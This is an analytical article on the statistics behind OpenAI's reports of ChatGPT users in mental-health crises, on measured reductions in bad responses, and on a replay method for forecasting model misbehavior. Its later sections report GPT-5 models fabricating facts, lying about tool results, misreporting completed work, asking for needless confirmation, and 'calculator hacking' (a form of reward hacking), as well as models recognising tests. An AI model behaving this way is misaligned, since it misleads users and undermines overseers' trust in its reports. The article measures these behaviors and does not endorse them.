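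Some accounts make plainer mistakes. Landymore writes in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering* that 2.4 million people are confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. The 0.15% rate gives half that number, and the total seems to include the 1.2 million people with signs of emotional attachment. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07% figure, although OpenAI counts them separately.

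The review *AI in Psychotherapy* makes two mistakes that nearly cancel out. It takes ChatGPT's traffic to be 2.4 billion messages and concludes that 2.4 million messages a week show signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.01% of 2.4 billion is 240,000. The traffic figure also looks like a daily total, since Chatterji and colleagues counted about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. They put the weekly total at 18 billion, and 0.01% of that is 1.8 million.

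OpenAI describes conversations that raise these safety concerns as "extremely rare". Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Arise News that 0.07% "sounds small" but is quite significant at population scale. The two descriptions are compatible, since 0.07% is about one user in 1,400 but amounts to 560,000 people, roughly the population of a large city.

The rate also depends on which messages are in the denominator. About one in 2,000 of all messages had suicidal signs. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. If all the messages with suicidal signs were in that group, they would make up about one in 38 of it. The real share is probably lower, because some would fall under health or other topics.

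### Weekly rates over a year

It is tempting to multiply 1.2 million by 52 to find how many people show signs of suicidal planning in a year. The result, 62 million, would be right only if nobody appeared in more than one week. If the same people appeared every week, the yearly number would be 1.2 million. With a constant number of cases each week, the relationship is:

people in a year = 52 × people in a week / average number of weeks in which each person appears

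If each affected user were counted in an average of four weeks a year, the yearly number would be about 16 million. OpenAI has not published that average, so the yearly number could be anywhere from one to 52 times the weekly number.

OpenAI could count the distinct users its classifier flags over a year, but false alarms would distort that count more than the weekly one. If the classifier wrongly flagged a random 0.05% of users each week, over a year it would wrongly flag about 2.6% of the people who use ChatGPT every week. The number of real cases would grow more slowly, because a crisis often lasts several weeks and the same person would be flagged repeatedly.

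### Applying the 2025 rate to 2026

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplies the 0.15% by 900 million users and gets 1.35 million people a week. If ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, the same method would give 840,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning.

These numbers are right only if the new users have the same rate as the old ones. If the original 800 million users stayed at 0.15% but another 400 million had a rate of 0.05%, the total would be 1.4 million. If the newcomers' rate were 0.3%, the total would be 2.4 million. There is good reason to expect some difference, because Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT had recently grown faster in low- and middle-income countries, and that people who signed up earlier send more messages.

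They also found that usage had grown among users from every sign-up period. Each extra message is another chance for a user to mention a crisis and for the classifier to make a mistake. In the earlier illustration, raising the average from 26 messages to 52 would double the share of users wrongly flagged, from 0.05% to 0.10%, even if no one's mental health changed.

ChatGPT has also changed. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, which had been criticized for agreeing too much with users, and introduced a version for teenagers that limits conversations on sensitive topics. Either change could affect who confides in ChatGPT and what they write.

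Researchers who extend the rate to other companies must make more assumptions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses OpenAI's 0.15% to estimate incidents involving chatbots. It estimates that weekly chatbot users in the United States, across all companies, rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. At a constant 0.15%, the number of people with signs of suicidal planning would rise from 51,000 to about 365,000, entirely because the number of users grew. The researchers acknowledge that any error in generalizing from ChatGPT matters more as OpenAI's share of the market falls.

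OpenAI does not appear to have published newer prevalence rates as of October 2026. Its newer mental health results come from tests of the model's replies, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Its first report on teenagers, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), gives figures for how long they spend on ChatGPT and how they respond to break reminders. OpenAI warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be directly comparable because its tools would change.

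Critics object partly to the lack of updates. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes Steven Adler, who formerly led safety research at OpenAI, as saying that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Raicu points out that the subtitle of OpenAI's announcement is about how much the model's replies had improved. The prevalence figures themselves were unflattering and drew unflattering headlines. But a company that decides when to publish can also withhold a rate that has risen, so a single voluntary figure cannot establish a trend.

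### Comparison with health surveys

Surveys of the general population find much higher rates of suicidal planning, mostly because they cover a whole year. In a 2025 survey of more than 60,000 people by the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2026), 5.3% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year and 1.8% reported making a plan. Among adolescents aged 12 to 17, the figures were 10.3% and 5.1%.

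The yearly rate of 1.8% among US adults is twelve times OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15%, but the two cover different lengths of time. They would match if people who make a suicide plan were in that state for an average of 4.3 weeks of the year, or nearly nine weeks if only half of them told ChatGPT about it in the weeks concerned. The two figures are therefore consistent with ChatGPT users having a higher rate than US adults, a lower one or the same.

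Age and country also affect the comparison. Chatterji and colleagues found that users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults, so ChatGPT's traffic comes disproportionately from the young, and its users live all over the world. World Health Organization surveys from 2001 to 2007, cited in *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries*, found that about 2% of people had suicidal thoughts in a year, in both richer and poorer countries. But for children and adolescents, the meta-analysis *Global Lifetime and 12-Month Prevalence of Suicidal Behavior* puts the yearly rate of suicide plans at 3.1% in developed countries and 10.3% in low- and middle-income ones. A fair comparison would need the age and country of ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI did not break its crisis rates down by either.

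People also disclose different things to surveys and chatbots. A survey asks everyone directly, but some won't answer. In SAMHSA's survey, 5.6% of adolescents did not want to report whether they had harmed themselves without suicidal intent. ChatGPT's classifier can only detect what people choose to write, which may be more or less than they would tell a survey. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025, had confided in ChatGPT for months, while her family did not know how serious her state was and her therapist did not know she was suicidal.

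For psychosis, the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of people aged 18 to 64 whom doctors had diagnosed with a first episode, and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, or about 0.5 a week. OpenAI's 0.07% is 70 per 100,000 a week, nearly 140 times as many.

The two figures in that ratio measure different things, so it is not evidence of an epidemic among ChatGPT users. Incidence counts each person once, at the start of an illness. OpenAI's rate can count someone with a long-standing illness every week, and it includes people with no diagnosis and people with mania who are not psychotic.

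Prevalence studies count everyone who has a psychotic disorder, whenever it began, so they are somewhat closer to what OpenAI measured. The median of 101 estimates in *Prevalence of psychotic disorders and its association with methodological issues* is 4.6 per 1,000 people, or 0.46%. OpenAI's figure is less than a sixth of that, but this comparison is poor too. The 101 estimates cover different periods, including whole lifetimes, and many people with a psychotic disorder have no acute symptoms in a given week or don't mention them to a chatbot.

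Even clinical figures depend heavily on how researchers find their cases. In Jongsma and colleagues' analysis of mostly European studies, those based on population registers reported about 2.5 times as much schizophrenia as those that counted people when they first contacted a service.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports a search of patient records at a large US medical center, which found psychosis involving AI in 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis. The paper describes this as converging with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. The hospital rate is a share of patients who already have a diagnosis, and it includes a case only if a clinician asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer.

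### Why the rates cannot show what ChatGPT causes

OpenAI's 0.07% figure covers signs of psychosis or mania from any cause. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, notes that the figure doesn't distinguish delusions associated with AI from psychosis in general. Landymore, however, presents OpenAI's figures as perhaps the clearest view yet of how often crises follow when a chatbot validates someone's delusions.

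If ChatGPT's 800 million users had psychotic disorders at the median rate of 0.46%, about 3.7 million of them would be ill even if they had never used a chatbot. The 560,000 could all come from that group. They could also include tens of thousands of people whom ChatGPT had made worse, without changing the total. To find how many people ChatGPT harmed, researchers would need to know how many of the 560,000 would have been in crisis without it.

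The published rate also doesn't measure whether a conversation helped. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a suicidal plan counts once that week, whether they then call a friend or the conversation pushes them closer to suicide. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Wired he hoped the improved model would direct more people to professional help, or help them get it sooner. If it did, more people in distress might turn to ChatGPT, which could raise the published rate.

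Individual cases can show more about what happened than a rate does. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports from people who had experienced such harms or seen them in someone else. Of these reports, 32.4% mentioned previous mental illness and only 5.9% mentioned previous psychosis. These figures fit what Mills Rodrigo (2026) suspects from anecdotal evidence in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, that people with no previous mental illness can develop delusions through chatbot use.

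But a report may omit an earlier illness, especially if a friend or relative wrote it. People also had first episodes of psychosis long before chatbots existed, and many people who have one now will have been using a chatbot beforehand. The reports come from people who chose to send them, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a plausible way for chatbots to contribute, in which a person's existing vulnerability and heavy use combine with the model's tendency to agree and to invent facts. The hospital study found many cases after the release of GPT-4o, which was known for agreeing too readily, but its researchers say its design cannot establish causation. More people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians may have become more likely to ask about them.

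The evidence that chatbots relieve distress has similar gaps. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. They may be right, but the figure depends on their own judgment of what would have happened without it. The review also cites a randomized trial in which Woebot, a chatbot built for mental health, reduced symptoms of depression over two weeks. Random assignment makes this much better evidence that the chatbot caused the improvement, but the trial tested a different product from ChatGPT and a milder problem than the crises in OpenAI's figures.

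Weekly totals also don't show how each user changes over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes how a minority of users seem to drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. OpenAI could follow the same users to see whether signs of distress appeared before or after heavy use. Signs that appeared afterward would not prove that heavy use caused them, since people often use a chatbot more because they are already becoming unwell.

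Comparing rates before and after a model update would be more informative. If signs of psychosis rose sharply within days of the update, while the classifier stayed the same and the users nearly so, the update would be a likely cause. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI first released the update to a random half of its users and the rate rose only among them. Researchers would then have to check that the new model had not just led people to write more openly about symptoms they already had.

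## How often ChatGPT responds badly in a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users are in crisis, along with figures on how ChatGPT responds to them. The company had updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, on October 3, and it measured the effect in three ways. It estimated how far bad responses had fallen in production traffic, asked clinicians to compare the new model with the older GPT-4o, and used automated graders to score the new model against the August 15 version of GPT-5 on difficult test conversations.

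| Area | Fall in bad responses, production | Fall compared with GPT-4o, clinicians | Acceptable responses on hard tests, August to October model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | 50% to 97% |

The new model did better on every measure, but the table doesn't show how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in a crisis.

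In the production figures, a response is bad if it does not "fully comply with desired behavior" under OpenAI's taxonomies. That standard seems strict. A response that encourages a delusion would fail, but so might a kind and sensible one that leaves out a helpline. OpenAI doesn't break the failures down by severity, so most of the 65% could have come from milder ones.

### A 65% reduction from an unknown rate

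A relative reduction gives the new rate only to someone who knows the old one:

new rate = old rate × (1 − reduction)

OpenAI did not publish the old rates. Since these cannot have been higher than 100%, the reductions alone show only that the new rate is at most 35% for mental health and for self-harm, and at most 20% for emotional reliance.

Self-harm shows how much this leaves open. By OpenAI's estimate, 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, which is about 9 million messages a week at the 18 billion that Chatterji and colleagues counted. If each of those messages gets one response, a 65% reduction could mean any of the following:

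| Bad responses before | Bad responses after | Number a week before | Number a week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.5% | 4.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 10% | 3.5% | 900,000 | 315,000 |
| 1% | 0.35% | 90,000 | 31,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.035% | 9,000 | 3,150 |

The denominator of the self-harm rate is uncertain too, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it is all ChatGPT responses or only those in conversations about self-harm. If it is all responses, the rate would also fall when fewer people wrote about suicide, even if the model hadn't changed.

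Without the underlying counts, readers also can't tell how uncertain the reduction is. If OpenAI found 20 bad responses in a sample from before the update and 7 in a sample of the same size from after it, the reduction is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 85%. If the counts were 2,000 and 700, the reduction would be the same, but the interval would be only 62% to 68%.

The 65% reduction for self-harm doesn't measure the effect of the October model alone, either. OpenAI observed it while rolling out "additional safeguards and the improved model" together, and around the same time it began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

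OpenAI has since published a percentage reduction along with the rates behind it. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses replayed conversations to predict that disallowed mental health responses will fall by roughly 40% compared with GPT-5.5, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The rounded rates would give a fall of a third, but either way the change is about one response in 10,000.

### What the clinicians did

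More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI with this work. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians that the company consults. Each did one or more of four things: write ideal responses to mental health prompts, analyze the model's responses, rate the safety of responses from different models, or give general advice. The 170 figure is therefore not a count of clinicians who tested the new model. The psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 responses, but OpenAI doesn't say how many people did the reviewing or whether they knew which model had written each response.

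The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, so n probably counts individual responses from both models. Here, too, the percentage reduction means little without the base rate. Suppose the 677 mental health responses were split evenly between the two models, as independent samples. If the clinicians disliked 40% of GPT-4o's responses, the 95% interval for the 39% reduction would be about 23% to 51%. If they disliked only 10%, the interval would include no improvement.

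The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced as the default in August, while the production figures and the automated scores use the August version of GPT-5 as their baseline. OpenAI had claimed in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% reduction would put the October model about 74% below GPT-4o. The clinicians found a difference of 39%, but the two figures need not agree, because the clinicians were using their own judgment to rate difficult conversations.

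The clinicians' result is even harder to reconcile with the automated scores. On the automated mental health test, the October model failed 8% of the time and the August GPT-5 failed 73% of the time. The clinicians found a failure rate 39% lower for the October model than for GPT-4o. If they had judged the same conversations by the same standard as the automated test, GPT-4o would have failed about 13% of the time. The August GPT-5 would then have failed more than five times as often as GPT-4o, the model it replaced, although OpenAI had found it better. Most likely the clinicians saw different conversations or applied a stricter standard, and the automated test was unusually hard on the August GPT-5.

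### Agreement between clinicians

When two clinicians rated the same response as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. OpenAI describes this as fair reliability. But two people who rated at random would also agree quite often, especially if both called most responses desirable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

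It is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

The middle of OpenAI's range is 74% agreement. If each clinician marks half the responses undesirable, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48. If each marks a fifth, chance agreement rises to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%, and kappa falls to 0.06 / 0.32 = 0.19.

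| Share each clinician marks undesirable | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 74% | Kappa at 77% | Chance that a second clinician confirms an "undesirable" rating, at 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 74% |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 35% |

The last column is perhaps easier to interpret than kappa. Suppose two clinicians each mark 20 of 100 responses as undesirable, and they disagree on 26. Each has then marked 13 that the other accepted, so they both marked only 7, compared with the 4 expected if they had marked at random.

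OpenAI published neither kappa nor the share of responses that the clinicians marked undesirable, so the real kappa could be anywhere in this table or somewhat outside it. The share was presumably lower for the new model than for GPT-4o, in which case kappa would also be lower at the same raw agreement.

### What disagreement means for an automated grader

OpenAI doesn't say how far it tuned its automated graders to clinicians' ratings. If it did tune them, raw agreement would be a poor way to check the result. A grader that called every response desirable would never catch a bad one, but it would agree 80% of the time with a clinician who marks a fifth undesirable. A perfect copy of one clinician would agree with another only about 74% of the time, because that is roughly how often the clinicians agreed with each other.

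When clinicians disagree because of random errors, their ratings can also make an improvement between models look smaller than it is. Suppose that every response is either good or bad, and that each clinician independently gets 15% of them wrong. Two clinicians would then agree about 74% of the time. If such clinicians marked 40% of GPT-4o's responses undesirable and 24% of the new model's, correcting for classifier error, with 85% recall and a 15% false positive rate, would give true rates of about 36% and 13%. The true reduction would be about 64%, compared with the measured 40%.

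Under the same assumptions, even a perfect chatbot would have 15% of its responses rated "undesirable". The October model failed only 8% of the automated mental health test, which consists of difficult conversations, so the grader was probably not imitating individual clinicians. It may have followed a consensus of several clinicians, or OpenAI's written taxonomy.

A consensus removes random errors, but some disagreement between clinicians may not be random. One psychiatrist may want the model to challenge a delusion at once, while another may think this drives the person away. An automated grader has to follow one policy, so its score measures how often the model follows that policy. OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so the automated scores will probably improve more than ratings from clinicians who disagree with the policy.

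### Production Benchmarks are hard cases

The mental health and emotional reliance scores also appear, apart from rounding, in the system card addendum that OpenAI published the same day. The addendum lists them under "Production Benchmarks", so they come from hard cases, conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. The August model's 73% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that 73% of users with signs of psychosis got a bad response that month.

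The usual metric, not_unsafe, is the share of responses that the grader does not consider disallowed under OpenAI's policies. OpenAI introduced the benchmarks because its models were scoring almost perfectly on earlier tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the conversations as closer to a "worst case". They are typically very long, and the new model has to continue them after earlier turns that contain undesired behavior from past models. Few users will ever put it in that situation.

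Choosing test cases that earlier models failed also favors new models. Suppose two models each mishandle 1% of crisis conversations, but not the same ones. A test made entirely of the older model's failures would give the older model a score near zero and the newer one nearly 100%, although neither is safer. OpenAI's tests won't be that lopsided, and the gains from August to October are probably real in part. But new kinds of failure enter such a test only after someone has noticed and added them.

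The announcement's self-harm scores, 77% and 91%, do not appear in the addendum. The addendum has two self-harm categories, with scores that rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for instructions. The announcement must have used a different test or standard. When OpenAI scored the same two models again for the GPT-5.1 card about two weeks later, both got 89.3% on intent, so the improvement in that category had disappeared. The August model's score on emotional reliance was 68.8% this time, compared with 50.7% before.

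Graders make mistakes here as well. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the score for hateful content fell to 86.8%. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. OpenAI also found false positives when it reviewed GPT-5.2's failures on a self-harm test with images.

OpenAI also runs the tests on the model without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT, such as separate systems that block or limit some content. This is a sensible way to check the model itself, but it is another reason a failure on the test might not reach a user.

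### When tests and live traffic disagree

For GPT-5.1, OpenAI published early results from A/B tests in live traffic, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. On the hard mental health cases, GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October model, failing 11.7% of the time compared with 5.6%. In live traffic it seemed slightly better, but OpenAI had low statistical confidence in that result. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test but better in live traffic, this time with high confidence. A model can improve on common, fairly easy conversations while getting worse on the rare ones that resemble the test.

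Evidence from another company supports the same conclusion, with some reservations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared test scores with real use for Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. On one set of 30 questions about suicide, Ash gave a direct answer 11.3% of the time. In 20,000 real conversations, psychologists found three cases (0.015%) in which a user at risk received no crisis resources. All three involved self-injury, and none involved suicide risk.

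The two figures are far apart, but they count different things. A direct answer isn't always a failure. GPT-5 directly answered every question that clinicians rated very low risk and none that they rated very high risk, which is roughly what one would want. The researchers also tested Ash without its separate safety classifier, while a real conversation counted as a failure only if neither Ash nor the classifier offered help. The psychologists read only conversations that a language model had flagged and the classifier had missed, so Stamatis and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound. That result also measures only whether crisis resources appeared, and a response that includes a helpline can still be harmful.

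### The simulated conversations of 2026

Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in 2026, OpenAI added new tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In these tests, a simulated user replies to each of the model's responses and tries to draw it into a bad one, and the grader checks every response. In the older tests, the conversation is fixed and the grader checks only the model's final response.

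A simulated test is closer to a real conversation than a fixed one is, because a model that responds well early may avoid trouble later, while one that responds badly has to continue from its own mistake. The score is the share of the model's messages that are acceptable, including any easy ones near the beginning, so 90% on a simulated test doesn't mean the same thing as 90% on a fixed one. The score also doesn't show how many conversations contained a bad message. If 10% of messages are bad and each conversation has ten messages, the bad ones could all fall in one conversation out of ten. If they occurred independently, about 65% of conversations would contain at least one.

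The simulated tests still use hard cases. On the mental health simulation, the share of bad messages fell from 18% with GPT-5.5 to 0.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 95% reduction. For the same two models, the forecast from ordinary traffic was the roughly 40% reduction mentioned above.

Scores for the same model also change between system cards. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4% on the self-harm simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) but 81.6% in *GPT-5.6* (August 2026 update). OpenAI cautions that policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should generally compare only scores within one table.

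For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI renamed the metric "safe completion rate" and extended the hard tests to conversations in which typically no single message reveals that the user intends harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on these tests. The extended tests address a weakness of simpler ones, because people in a crisis often don't say so directly.

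In the August update, the results from simulation and live use also conflict. On the self-harm simulation, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave bad responses in 9.9% of its messages, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. The difference was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. It released the model and promised to investigate the disparity.

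The weakness may appear only with adversarial users, but the online experiments may also have been too small to detect it. Unsafe self-harm responses are rare in live traffic, at 3.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, so an experiment with 100,000 responses from each model would include only about four unsafe ones from the old model. If the new model's rate were three times as high, it would produce about 11, which would often not be a statistically significant increase. With a million responses from each model, a tripling would be clear. OpenAI did not publish the size of its experiments.

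## Misbehavior per 100,000 turns in the GPT-5 series

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement reported reductions in bad responses but not the underlying rates. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published rates for 20 kinds of misbehavior by ChatGPT's reasoning models. They had forecast the GPT-5.4 rates by replaying older conversations with that model, a method they call deployment simulation, and then measured the rates in real use.

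Three of the same researchers described an early version of the method in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, posted on OpenAI's research blog in December 2025. Most of the later paper's categories of misleading behavior came from that post. According to OpenAI, the work also showed that replay could predict whether a new model would bring very large increases in misbehavior. OpenAI then piloted the method in its GPT-5.4 system card in March 2026.

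### How the replay works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off there.
2. The new model writes the next response, in an environment built to resemble ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each category, and grade the responses. The flagged rate is the forecast.
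5. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic from the new model and compare the two rates.

For GPT-5.4, the openings came from conversations with GPT-5.2, and the measurement covered the period from 7 to 21 days after release. Each replay is one response long, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted or how the conversation would have continued. In preliminary experiments, replaying several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

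Replay also makes it harder for the model to recognize a test. When asked to classify conversations as tests or real use, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the share was 98.9% to 100%.

The same graders produce the forecast and the later measurement, so a close match between the two doesn't show that the graders are right. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 both times, the forecast can match the measurement exactly even though both rates are too high.

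### Who is missing from the traffic

The 1.3 million conversations date from August 7, 2025 to March 26, 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All are with the Thinking versions, so multiplying the rates by ChatGPT's total traffic would be a mistake.

Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments, Enterprise accounts, the API, Codex, OpenAI employees and users who opted out of data sharing. Some of these exclusions probably affect the rates. People may choose a Temporary Chat, or opt out of data sharing, to discuss something private, such as sex or suicide. Leaving out Enterprise accounts and attachments removes a lot of office work, in which a model has many chances to misreport a document's contents or what it did with a spreadsheet. API traffic includes other companies' products, such as companion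 apps, whose users and instructions may be quite different from ChatGPT's.

Excluding even a small share of chats could noticeably change the overall rate. If a tenth of all responses were in excluded chats, and unsafe self-harm responses were ten times as common there, the overall rate would be 7.0 per 100,000 instead of the 3.7 measured for GPT-5.4. Nobody has published rates for the excluded traffic.

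### Forecasts and measured rates for GPT-5.4

All the figures in this table are flagged responses per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
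| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claims background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| States that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
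| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The first nine categories cover misleading or otherwise unwanted conduct, and their graders also read the model's chain of thought. A fabricated fact, for example, is a claim the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. Confirmation hacking means asking the user for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. The other eleven categories cover content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The "mental health" category covers responses that reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

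The misleading behaviors are much more common than the forbidden content. Excluding statements about being tested, they make up at most 1.13% of GPT-5.4's responses, since some responses may fall into several categories. The forbidden content makes up at most 0.31%.

The same sum for GPT-5.2 is at most 0.95%, but OpenAI had earlier reported a deception rate of 1.6% for that model in production traffic. The two publications must therefore use different categories or graders.

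The rate of lying about tools, meaning false reports of what a tool returned, tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, almost exactly as the replay had predicted. The replay was much less accurate for emotional reliance. It predicted a rate of 10.6, slightly below GPT-5.2's, but the measured rate was 32.1.

The simulated conversations with adversarial users were also misleading about emotional reliance. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reports that the share of bad messages on that test fell from 4.7% with GPT-5.2 to 1.5% with GPT-5.4. The flagged rate in live traffic, however, rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level.

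### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. A user may then think the answer is based on sources that the model never looked up. OpenAI calls this "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" in the GPT-5.4 card.

Williams and colleagues describe a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. It is the only significant new kind of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic from the GPT-5 series. Their automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before GPT-5.1's release, but they established this only afterward. The behavior was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would find something rarer.

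This category had the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4. The replay suggested the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Such an error could arise because users start different conversations with the new model or because the replay environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay openings from its own live conversations, which removed the first difference. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

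They suspect the main cause was their software for generating responses, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. Behavior that depends on how the browser tool works is especially likely to change with the environment.

### The estimates published before release

The table shows the researchers' revised forecasts, not the ones OpenAI published when it released GPT-5.4. In the system card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. The rate measured later was 63.4, about 36% higher. The revised forecast was 36.5, so the revision made the error for harassment larger.

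OpenAI had expected the rates in production to be lower than the card's estimates, because ChatGPT has other safeguards besides the model's own training. But the measured rates were higher in 10 of the 11 categories of forbidden content, and lower only for violent wrongdoing. The rate for sexual content was 110.2 per 100,000 turns, compared with an estimate of 47.1, and the rate for emotional reliance was 32.1, compared with 9.6. It isn't clear whether the measured rates include responses that another safeguard blocked before the user saw them.

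The card also gives rates for GPT-5.2, so its figures imply a direction of change for each category. Only 4 of the 11 implied directions were correct. The measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in five categories, and the implied direction was correct for only one of these, extremism. The card's figures implied that hate, emotional reliance and sexual content involving minors would become rarer, but all three became more common.

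OpenAI used these estimates mainly to check for large regressions, and the absolute rates stayed low. But the estimates were the only GPT-5.4 forecasts published before the model's release, and they were much less accurate than the revised forecasts.

### How the forecasts compared with simpler methods

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two alternatives, one based on OpenAI's hard-case tests and one made by assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rate as GPT-5.2 in every category.

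The replay did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases and the nine categories that have hard-case tests, measured rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the hard-case tests in 7.

Three of the hard-case tests' six misses were in extremism. Every model had a perfect score on that test, so it couldn't predict any change, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard-case tests in 7 of 10, a much narrower lead. Nine of the original 13 cases come from releases before GPT-5.4, which the researchers analyzed in hindsight. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the hard-case tests 9 times, about as often as random guessing.

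Predicting the size of a rate is harder. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of flagged responses they later counted. Replay scored better than assuming no change from the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The data therefore don't support the hypothesis that replay predicts rates better than that assumption.

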